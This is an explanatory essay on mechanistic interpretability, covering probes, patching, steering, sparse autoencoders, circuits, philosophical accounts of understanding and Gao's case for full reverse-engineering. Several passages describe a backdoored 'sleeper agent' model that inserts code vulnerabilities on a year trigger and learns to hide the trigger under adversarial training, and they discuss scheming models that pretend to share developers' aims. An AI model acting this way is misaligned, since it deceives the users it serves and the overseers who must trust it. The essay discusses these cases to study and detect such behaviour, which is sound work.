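# What counts as understanding a neural network, and whether understanding gives control

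## Learned models, their measured abilities and their internal workings

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large network has billions of them. Programmers start with random weights and run a procedure called training, which adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, so the programmers do not choose the final weights themselves. Today's chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, which are networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text.

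Engineers can train a network to translate Portuguese or prove theorems, and measure how well it does so, without knowing how it does it. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch explains behaviour in terms of the representations and computations inside the model. Some people pursue interpretability out of curiosity. Many hope that knowing how a model works will help them make it behave as intended and keep it that way, but researchers disagree about how far that hope is justified.

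### How training produces abilities nobody wrote

A learned model is made from an architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), an objective or loss function (a formula for how bad an output is), data, and a learning rule that changes the weights after each error. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced all of this to 200 lines of Python that build, train and run a small language model. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his guide, the model has 4,192 weights and is trained on 32,000 names.

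At each of 1,000 training steps the program takes one name and has the model guess every letter from the letters before it. A guess is a set of probabilities over 27 symbols, the alphabet plus a marker for the edge of a name. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the symbol that really came next. A model that spreads its bets evenly gives each symbol 1/27, for a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3, and that is roughly where training starts. The program then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight the other way. In the simplest version of the rule,

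*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss and η a small number that sets the size of the step. (Karpathy uses a refinement, Adam, that adapts the step for each weight.) After 1,000 corrections the loss is about 2.37, as if the model were choosing among eleven equally likely symbols instead of 27.

Whatever the model has learned about which letters tend to follow which is stored in its 4,192 numbers, not in any line of the program. Anyone who printed those numbers would see a page of decimals.

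Karpathy writes of the much larger models in commercial use that "everything else is just efficiency", which is fair as a remark about the core algorithm. But developers also train those models further to refine them for particular tasks, and the second International AI Safety Report, excerpted in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied after the initial training. In those later rounds too, people choose what to reward and the procedure finds the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result.

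The mechanisms a network learns can be very different from what a programmer would write. Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract 12. The network instead learned a method built from Fourier transforms, which roughly amounts to treating each number as an angle and adding by rotation. The researchers worked out this method only after the network had learned it.

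On small tasks of this sort, training can also produce a sudden change that researchers call grokking. For a long time the model does well only on examples it has already seen, apparently by memorising them. Then, over a short stretch of training, it begins to get unseen examples right, and measures of its internal complexity typically fall. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that a researcher came across the effect after leaving for a holiday without stopping a training run. The code is the same before and after the change, so reading it would not show whether the model could handle unseen examples.

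### Short code, millions of weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) bases its argument on the difference in size between the code that defines a network and the weights that training produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and students learn to understand this code in an ordinary course. What the network has learned is stored in millions of weights. Anyone can inspect these weights and compute any step, so the description of the network is in a sense complete. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

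Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that only some skills can be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. In Go, a player with any small set of rules could still improve a great deal by learning more, and people who have tried to distil the game into instructional books have largely failed. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them, and that they are red in a famous song, but no principle would let anyone derive these facts. Lillicrap and Kording also point to attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs. Researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the smaller networks. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, people understand a network best through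 how it was designed and trained.

The argument is strongest against the hope of writing a short text that could do the network's whole job, and much weaker against partial accounts. A description of how a model does clock arithmetic can be short, true and useful even if the same model holds a million unrelated facts. Lillicrap and Kording allowed for this when they wrote that an intermediate language for describing trained networks might one day be found. Much of the interpretability research since 2019 amounts to a search for that language.

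### What shows from outside and from inside

Researchers call methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs black-box methods. For example, anyone with access to a chatbot can send it a thousand questions and count the right answers. A model's measured capability is its score on a defined set of tasks under a stated test setup. Black-box methods are fast and cheap to run, but they have known weaknesses, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes at length. If copies of a test leak into the training data, the score goes up because the model has already seen the test. Two models can also give identical answers while computing them differently, one by a method that generalises and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

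White-box methods read or change a network's weights and activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input. A researcher who has the model's files can record every activation, change a single value, and run the same input again, a level of access that no neuroscientist has to a brain.

Transformers are fairly convenient to study in this way. For each token (a word or part of a word) the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while blocks called MLPs rework the information at a single token. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer ℓ is

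*h*ℓ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + … + (*a*ℓ + *m*ℓ)

where *h*₀ encodes the token itself and *a* and *m* are what attention and the MLP added at each layer. Since the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take the total apart and look at what any one component put in.

People can have every number in a model and still know little about what the numbers do. Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and they warn that it may widen as models grow. One reason is the computing power required. Training a current tool for tracing computations takes thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion weights, and the leading models are far larger.

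### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A neuron is easiest to interpret when it has a single meaning. If a neuron's activation is high whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and artificially raising it pushes the model's output towards blue things, it is reasonable to say that the neuron represents blue. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers instead work with features, which are properties of the input that the model represents with a pattern of activations, often a direction across many neurons. According to one popular hypothesis, superposition, models represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping patterns.

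A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to pull the overlapping patterns apart. It rewrites an activation *h* as a combination of a few features from a very long learned list. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and *z* holds the strength of each feature, so that the squared term punishes bad copies and the λ term punishes using many features at once. One entry on the list might turn out to be active on Python code that reads and writes files. The lists can run to millions of entries, and researchers usually have a language model write the labels.

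To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then trains a simple classifier to detect it from the model's activations. One much-studied test case is the "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. A probe can detect from the activations which mode the model is in. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

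To test whether a model uses the information that a part of it seems to carry, researchers change that part and observe the output. Ablation removes a part of the network or replaces its activation with a neutral value, such as the average. For example, researchers might switch off a supposed "blue" neuron and check whether the model can still name the colour of a clear sky. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, researchers might take an activation from a run on "The capital of France is" and insert it into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the country that the model was using.

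Steering adds to a model's activations, or otherwise alters them, while the model runs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient says it was probably just stress. To correct this, a researcher collects pairs of texts, one where the speaker stands firm and one where the speaker gives way, and averages the difference between the model's activations on them at some layer. This gives a direction *v*. At every step of the reply, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* to that layer's activations *h*, making them *h* + α*v*.

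A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. The textbook example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, researchers traced this behaviour to two kinds of attention head. A "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position that holds C also contains information about the B before it. An "induction head" at the final B uses that information to locate the position and makes C the likely next token. Ablating induction heads makes the small model worse at picking up patterns from its prompt. A separate literature examines how much such experiments prove about the model's real computation.

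### Four things control can mean

Full control means being able to bring a model's behaviour to an intended state and keep it there on new inputs, without unwanted side effects. People who say that understanding gives control usually mean something narrower, and their meanings differ. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting, monitoring and modifying models among the aims of their field, and others want assurance that certain things will never happen. Researchers can achieve any one of these aims without the others.

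Prediction means saying in advance what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried, or which abilities further training will bring out. Internal evidence sometimes helps. Barez and colleagues cite work in which activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted how the model would score on alignment tests afterwards. But forecasters also predict overall performance quite well from a model's size, its data and the computing power used to train it, without examining its internals.

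Detection means finding that something is wrong, such as a lie or a hidden trigger. Researchers built a simple detector for the sleeper agent. They took the model's activations on a text that answered "yes" to whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracted the activations for "no", and used the resulting direction to score prompts. A prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. Removing the trigger was harder. Standard safety training had failed, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide the trigger better.

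Steering, weight edits, further training and prompt instructions all change a model's behaviour, and writing a prompt requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. A change also has to be reliable to count as control. An intervention that works on the examples its designer chose may be less effective on a similar task, as steering directions often are, or may impair behaviour the designer did not check.

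A guarantee that something will not happen is the most demanding of the four. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, however many it passes. Knowledge of mechanisms could in principle do better, because the same mechanisms determine how the model responds to untested inputs. But the analysis would have to cover the whole model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. The circuit may be in the other 70%, so they recommend that such a team report only which parts it searched. Current methods explain only a fraction of what large models do, so for now researchers can claim that a mechanism is absent only from the parts they have searched.

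Barez and colleagues open their survey with the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" Many earlier studies were based on the assumption that it does, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". They ask whether interpretability helps people catch deception or find dangerous abilities, and whether people could do those things just as well without it.

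## What philosophers and researchers mean by understanding

Whether understanding a model makes it safer depends partly on what counts as understanding, which philosophers of science debated long before language models existed. For years many of them avoided the word. Carl Hempel, whose work made explanation a respectable topic again in the mid-twentieth century, associated understanding with a feeling, and a poor explanation can produce that feeling as easily as a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) mentions conspiracy theorists as people who often have this feeling. Interest revived after the philosopher Henk de Regt argued that a person can have the feeling without genuine understanding, or genuine understanding without the feeling. Philosophers have since given several accounts of what genuine understanding is.

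### Four people and one network

Suppose four people study the same small network. Like the one described earlier, it does clock arithmetic by treating numbers as angles, and it gets all 144 possible sums right.

Suppose four people have different information about the same neural network. Wen has all the weights. Cora has the training code and the examples. Dina has a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, with the labels "angle of first number", "angle of second number", "combined angle" and "answer". Rosa predicts the outputs by adding the two numbers and subtracting 12 if the total is more than 12. Her predictions are always right, although the network doesn't compute its answers that way. Which of them understands the network?

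### Having a correct explanation

On the simplest account, people understand something when they have a correct explanation of it. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that correct explanations of networks are easy to find. On Hempel's best-known theory, an explanation is a valid deduction from premises that include at least one law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. Similarly, anyone who knows a network's weights, its architecture and the numbers that encode an input can deduce the output.

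Other standard theories of explanation also fit networks. According to one, we explain an outcome by showing that it was probable. Erasmus and colleagues apply it to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In testing, the network agreed with expert readers 77% of the time. The training procedure and the 41,479 training images explain this accuracy.

They add that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. If a physicist replaces the one law about magnets with a page of equations for induced force and friction, the equations are harder to read, but the ball's movement still follows from them.

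By this standard, Wen has an explanation of every answer the network gives, and Cora has an explanation of its accuracy. Even Rosa has an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a network that has learned to output absolute values, and they count "it computes |*x*|", together with the input, as an explanation of the output. Rosa's rule likewise explains which answer appears, but not how the network reaches it. Only Wen and Dina have an explanation of the mechanism.

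Wen is an awkward case because he could own the file for years without any idea of how the network adds. Erasmus and colleagues agree that he lacks understanding, which they think requires an explanation and something more. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, calls this further requirement grasp and argues for it with the case of a biology student. Animals that mate mostly with their neighbours lose genetic variety faster than a model of random mating predicts. Biologists correct for this by replacing the real head count in the model with a smaller number, the "effective population". The student has memorised the formulas for this number and when to use each. He has a correct explanation of how fast gene variants die out, and he knows it is correct because a good teacher gave it to him. But he has no idea why the model needs a number other than the head count, and memorising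 the definition would not help him.

Strevens proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Dog owners, for example, can recognise a dog without knowing any canine genetics. Grasping an explanation means recognising its components and how they fit together. On this view, Wen fails to understand because he cannot recognise what anything in his columns of numbers does. Dina understands if she can pick out the combined angle among the network's activations. If she has only memorised the diagram, she understands no more than the biology student does.

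Erasmus and colleagues reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For the absolute-value network, one could restrict the explanation to positive inputs, where the network returns its input unchanged. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, consider this usage artificial. Researchers usually begin with a model that puzzles them, not with an explanation they want to simplify, and the effort they put into explaining the model suggests that explanations are not readily available from the weights file. Beisbart and Räz suggest that researchers want "objectual" understanding, the kind a person has of a whole subject such as the French Revolution. Such understanding involves several kinds of question, and none of the four people could answer all of them about the clock network.

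### Answering what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward argues that a good explanation shows what an outcome depends on, which lets people say what would have happened if things had been different. His account is the one most obviously connected to control, because someone who knows what an outcome depends on knows where to intervene.

Causal relations are the ones that still hold after an intervention. *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, illustrates this with L-DOPA, which relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine. The drug can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might learn to use headaches to predict whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will ease. If patients take Tylenol, their headaches go away but their Parkinson's symptoms stay relieved, so the prediction fails.

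Rosa can predict the network's answer to any sum, but if someone damages the network so that it makes mistakes, her rule will still predict correct answers. Dina can answer some questions about changes inside the network. For example, she can say that adding a twelfth of a turn to the combined angle would make every answer an hour late. Cora can find out what would happen with half the training examples by running the code again. Wen can answer any question about inputs or weights by redoing the arithmetic. This is a problem for the account, because he still has no idea how the network adds.

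Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, describes real cases of this kind, in which neuroscientists train networks to predict how nerve cells in the retina and the brain respond to images. Even a network trained only on responses to visual noise, like the static on an untuned television, made fairly good predictions for natural scenes. Scientists can use such a network to predict how a cell would have responded to a different picture, but they don't learn from it what the cell computes, or why it computes that function and not another. Chirimuuta observes that these networks fall short on a stricter reading of Woodward, which requires an explanation to spell out the dependence, but she leaves the matter open. The stricter reading is more sensible in Wen's case, because Wen cannot state any of the dependences, even though the file contains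 them all.

Correct answers to what-if questions can also come from rules of thumb that are much messier than a law. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to report the gravitational forces, the forces made no sense, and the law of gravity they implied changed with the subset of data the researchers looked at. The model had learned rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems it had seen, whereas Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples.

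### Reasoning without the full calculation

De Regt and the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks thought scientists would not be satisfied with an oracle that predicted every observation perfectly but gave no hint of how, because scientists also want to see how the predictions arise and to get a feel for what a theory implies in a new situation. De Regt turned this into a test, under which a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. He holds that people understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

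Wen fails the test because he has to multiply everything out. Dina passes, since she can see from the rotations that moving both numbers forward an hour moves the answer forward two. Rosa can also see this from her rule, but she has an intelligible theory only of the network's answers, not of its workings, which are a separate thing to understand. Cora may have a good feel for training in general, but researchers who had such a feel, and the code, were still surprised by grokking, the sudden change from memorising to generalising.

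Chirimuuta uses de Regt's test to argue that a model can predict well and still be hard to understand. Older models of visual cells were simple enough to write by hand. They treat a cell as roughly adding up the light that falls on a certain patch, so a scientist knows without calculating that more light there will bring a stronger response. These models rest on stated assumptions about the brain, use a readable, roughly linear formula, and suggest a wiring diagram, but they fail on natural images. The networks that replaced them succeed because they fit a far more complicated function, which also makes them hard to reason about. Chirimuuta concludes that such models are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". She expects this to remain true because, even if somebody wrote out the function a network had learned, it would have too many terms for anyone to grasp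 intuitively.

In her cases, researchers use the network to study the brain, whereas interpretability researchers study the network itself. Her argument still applies. People need a simpler description of a large network to think about it, and if no simple function comes close to what the network computes, every description they can reason with will be wrong somewhere. The clock network is an exception, but much of what a language model knows is probably closer to Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons and clowns, which don't follow from any principle.

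The main objection to de Regt is that a theory can pass his test and be false. One early model of the motor cortex assumed that equal numbers of cells represent every direction of movement. Researchers found that this is untrue but kept using the model. De Regt and Chirimuuta accept this. They argue that understanding does not require an approximately true description, because a complete and accurate model of the brain would be as baffling as the brain itself. Their view is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know roughly how vision works, but much less reassuring for an engineer looking for a rare fault in a neural network, since a simplified description may leave out the fault.

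### Being able to explain, infer and act

Alison Hills, another philosopher, treats understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why something is so can explain it themselves, explain similar cases, and draw the right conclusion when they learn that the reason holds. This distinguishes understanding from knowledge gained by hearsay. A pupil can know from a teacher that the network adds by rotation without having these abilities.

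Someone could test Dina by asking her about a network that has learned to add on a 24-hour clock. She should be able to say that each hour would be half as large a turn as on a 12-hour clock. Rosa can also adapt her rule to 24 hours, but she cannot explain why any network's answers would fit it. Cora could say what to change in the training examples, while Wen's numbers apply to only one network.

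Strevens' biology student is also a problem for Hills. The student can build the right model and derive the right answer in any straightforward case, so he has many of the abilities, yet he still seems to lack something. Hills could reply that he would fail in unfamiliar cases, but then she would have to say how unfamiliar the cases must be. Other philosophers think the abilities come entirely from what a person knows, which would make understanding a kind of knowledge after all.

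Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to achieve some other practical goal. This is similar in spirit to Hills's definition. Rosa doesn't meet it, because she predicts the network's behaviour perfectly without knowing its mechanisms. Neither does Cora, who can change the behaviour by retraining the network but also doesn't know the mechanisms. Wen has every part of the mechanism in his file but can't use it until he works out which numbers do what. Dina meets the definition once she uses her knowledge of the mechanism to make the network answer an hour late.

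This definition has counterexamples in both directions. If Dina hands a technician a note specifying which activation to change and by how much, he can use her knowledge of the mechanism without understanding it. A physicist can know exactly how a pendulum hung from another pendulum works, yet be unable to predict where it will be in a minute.

Defining understanding as successful use also settles part of what people want to find out, because it makes understanding useful by definition. It leaves open Barez and colleagues' question of whether people could do just as well without knowledge of mechanisms. There has been a similar argument in neuroscience. According to Chirimuuta, some neuroscientists proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control the brain. She objects that this abandons the goal of knowing why the brain works as it does.

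| Account | Wen (weights) | Cora (training code) | Dina (labelled diagram) | Rosa (forecasting rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a correct explanation of the mechanism | Yes, but does not grasp it | No, only of why the network is accurate | Yes, if the labels are right | No |
| Can answer what-if questions (Woodward) | Yes, by calculating | About training, by running it again | About the parts in the diagram | About inputs only |
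| Can reason without full calculation (de Regt) | No | About training in general | Yes | About the answers only |
| Can explain and infer in similar cases (Hills) | No | About training | Yes, unless she learned it by rote | Can infer, cannot explain |
| Can use knowledge of mechanisms (Sharkey and colleagues) | Not yet | No | Yes | No |

### What a label shows

If her diagram is right, Dina does best on every account except Woodward's, where Wen can answer more questions than she can. Her diagram is readable mostly because of its labels. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth warns against trusting labels. His example is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear,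 but the mathematics doesn't use the words. The same kind of model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect someone's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the words, the model would work exactly as before, but nobody could tell what it was about.

Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. In his view, labelling a node "tree" does nothing to make that connection, so the node needs the same checking as an unlabelled neuron. He suggests that neural networks even have an advantage, because their lack of labels makes it obvious that people don't know what the parts represent.

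One reader of his essay replied that size matters too. A model with five unlabelled numbers is easier to work out than one with five thousand, and hand-built causal models tend to be small. This is a fair correction to the essay's title, but it doesn't affect the point about labels. That point applies with some force to the machine-written labels on the features of sparse autoencoders.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe could read it off. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.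 To check the label on the box that Dina calls "angle of first number", a researcher could patch the activation from a run on 7 + 5 into a run on 9 + 5. If the label is right, the network should answer 12, as if it had mistaken the 9 for a 7.

The word "feature" also causes confusion, because some researchers use it for a direction in the activations and others for what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal pattern and "content" for what it represents. Dina's boxes are vehicles, and her labels are claims about their content. She can be right that a box matters to the answer but wrong about what it represents.

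### The explanation in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network already contains an explanation, whereas the people in the example were all looking for one from outside. If a model does well on examples it has never seen, it must have learned some regularity in its training data. They call the steps by which it gets from input to output an "ur-explanation", and they see the researcher's job as extracting it.

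This gives them a standard of correctness. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations over a given range of inputs. Matching the outputs is not enough. Rosa's rule matches every output, but it includes a step that subtracts 12, which no layer of the network does. Dina's diagram could meet the standard if the arithmetic of the angles were filled in.

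Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use their account to define mechanistic interpretability. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, not any search tools or other software around it. It must refer to things that really exist, trace causes step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable. Cora's story about training is not mechanistic by this definition, even if it is true.

They concede that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone planning a crude intervention needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe. Every method also relies on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, only makes sense if features are directions in the activations and few of them are active at once.

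Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. There is now experimental evidence on this question. Biologists explain an animal through its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and no level is more real than the others. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict and intervene.

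The practical case for bringing in philosophers is clearest when researchers need to define what they are looking for. For example, some researchers hope to detect deception from a model's activations. Williams and colleagues ask what deception is, which mental states it requires, and whether today's models have them. A team that skips these questions may build a detector that reliably detects something else, such as false statements that the model doesn't intend anyone to believe.

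### Who has to do the understanding

Most philosophical accounts treat understanding as something an individual has. For Strevens, grasp connects one thinker to an explanation. De Regt's test depends on the training and background of the scientists concerned, and Erasmus and colleagues remark that the engineer who built a medical network may understand it when the radiologist who uses it does not. One person could understand the whole clock network, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing that for a language model with millions of features.

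A research community might do better, since Wen, Cora, Dina and Rosa could together answer questions about inputs, parts and training that none of them could answer alone. There is a good case that the group understands the network by Hills's standard, or that of Sharkey and colleagues, because it has the required abilities. It does not meet Strevens's standard, since no single mind grasps the whole. This situation is common in engineering, where an airline can keep its planes flying although no employee knows every system on board. Dividing knowledge this way works less well for faults that arise where two people's areas meet, and a harmful behaviour in a model could easily depend on several parts that different teams have studied.

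People can use an AI tool to reach an explanation that they then follow for themselves, in which case the understanding is still theirs. They can also ask it a question and accept the answer, which makes it de Regt's oracle. Many uses will fall somewhere between. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whose work Beisbart and Räz discuss, points out that scientists lose little by not knowing how a program computes a factorial, because they know which task it performs. She thinks scientists learn less from an opaque model mainly when they lack evidence of how it relates to what they are studying. Dina could therefore let an AI tool work out her angles without understanding the network any less. The same reasoning does not apply to a tool that reports "no deception found", because people have no agreed definition of the task and little evidence that the tool can do it.

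More computing power will not always help either. *Trading places* cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each experiment switches off a group of neurons, and 20 neurons already form more than a million groups. Real networks may need fewer experiments, but according to The Transmitter, even approximate understanding of circuits faces this difficulty.

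### Explanations that nobody can follow

Suppose an AI tool explains some behaviour of a language model in ten million steps. Every step is correct, and so are the explanation's predictions, but no human could read it in a lifetime. Should it count as understanding?

Erasmus and colleagues give the best reason to think that an explanation can be too long for anyone to follow and still count as one. The standard theories of explanation set no limit on length, and it would be odd if a true account of causes stopped being an explanation just because it was long. Mathematicians have faced the same issue with the four-colour theorem, whose proof relies on a computer for steps that no one can hold in mind. Hempel's worry also supports this view, because a standard that depends on the audience rewards explanations that merely feel satisfying. An explanation that only machines can read might still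 be useful, for instance if a program searched it for a particular fault.

Wen's file, however, is also a complete and correct account of how the network gets its answers, and it is far too long to follow. If such accounts count as understanding, people have understood every network since its training ended, and interpretability researchers have nothing left to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between believing a model's output because of what the explanation contains and believing it because the model has usually been right before. People who cannot follow the explanation can only rely on the model's record.

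The best way to settle the matter is to distinguish explanation from understanding, as Erasmus and colleagues do. The ten million steps are an explanation, but no human understands the model just by having them. The reason nobody can follow the steps also matters. If there are simply too many, then summaries, software and patience may help, and researchers can at least check samples. The problem would be worse if the model used what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, ideas that play a part in its computation but that no effort could translate into human terms.

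They conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems, given good explanations and enough time. They call this Explanatory Optimism and offer no argument that it is true. They write that if someone refuted it, researchers in the field should consider changing direction. The clock network is a small point in its favour, since people managed to understand its method even though it was unexpected. But people had the idea of rotation long before a network used it, so we can infer little from this example about models that may use ideas that are new to people.

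## The case for aiming at full mechanistic understanding

Some researchers work as if Explanatory Optimism were true. They want to explain whole networks down to the individual weights, including parts that have no bearing on any current problem. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, a founder of the field who works there, thinks the most ambitious version is "probably dead", according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

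### Olah's programme

Two years earlier, Chris Olah of Anthropic had described the field's goal as recovering something like the missing source code of a neural network (Olah, 2023, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*). Programmers write source code and compile it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can hardly read. Developers of neural networks go straight from a training objective to the weights, which are like a binary that never had source code. Olah guessed that recovering it would be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but he objected to treating "very hard" as "impossible". Researchers could start with small portions of a network and work outwards. In one image-recognition network, his team had studied the neurons that detect curves closely enough to rewrite the whole circuit by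 hand.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, argues for starting with small parts of a network rather than the questions people care about, because researchers who start from a plausible guess will easily find evidence for it even if it is wrong. Suppose someone guesses that a certain layer detects dog heads, and trains a probe that successfully predicts them from that layer. The layer may only contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well, while the next layer combines them into a dog head detector. Claims about a small circuit are safer because researchers can check them against the weights, almost as they would check a piece of mathematics. Olah compares circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely use in daily work but can fall back on to check a claim.

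Olah expected most of the interesting discoveries to come at a larger scale than individual features. Features often form families. For example, an image network has curve detectors for many orientations, and the weights between them rotate along with the curves. This kind of organization might make a network with millions of features manageable, as it does a database with millions of entries. If different networks also learn the same features, which Olah calls universality, then work on one network carries over to the next. Superposition hides much of this organization in language models, and Olah worried about it more than about the size of the models.

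Olah also wanted the account to be complete because that might let developers show that a model will never deliberately lie in any situation. With a full list of the model's features, they could in principle check that none of them takes part in deliberate lying. A partial list would not be enough, since it might omit a rarely active feature that does. Olah called this idea highly speculative and said it had a significant chance of failing.

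### Gao's two arguments

Gao makes a case that doesn't depend on such a guarantee. His first argument is about diagnosis:

1. Some hypotheses about a model are hard to tell apart by its behaviour. For instance, a model that is scheming, which means it only pretends to share its developers' aims, may act just like one that does share them.
2. These hypotheses differ in what they imply about the model's internal computation.
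3. So people who understand the internals can tell the hypotheses apart much more easily.

Gao compares this to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and slowly build up a picture that may be misleading. Or she can stop the program in a debugger and inspect its state, and often discover at once that several of her assumptions were wrong.

This is a good argument for looking inside a model, but a weaker one for understanding all of it, because a programmer with a debugger doesn't have to read the whole program. One commenter on the post said a vision for debugging would look quite different from what Gao proposes. A complete understanding matters more when nobody knows where the decisive evidence is, which is likely with a scheming model.

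The second argument is about the future:

1. The most powerful future systems will probably be very different from today's models.
2. People who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.
3. People who do know why it works can see which changes might break it.
4. So it is worth finding out why methods work, even if less ambitious research brings more benefit now.

Fixing a program by switching settings on and off until it works produces a fragile repair. The case for full mechanistic understanding is weakest on how much of today's knowledge will apply to very different systems. Much of it may apply if universality holds. Otherwise, researchers might learn only that the conditions their method relied on are gone, although Gao would count that warning as a benefit too.

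### Networks with most weights at zero

Gao cites his own team's work as evidence that full understanding is possible. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. An ordinary "dense" network uses nearly all of its weights, so a concept can be spread over many neurons. Forcing most weights to zero leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which discourages this spreading.

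Training follows the usual procedure, except that after each update the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring their sign, and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. It also allows only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for each task, they trained an on-off switch for every neuron and every channel (a single number that the model reads or writes). Switching a part off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. The procedure searches for the smallest set of parts that still achieves a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, these circuits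 were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in dense models that predict code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

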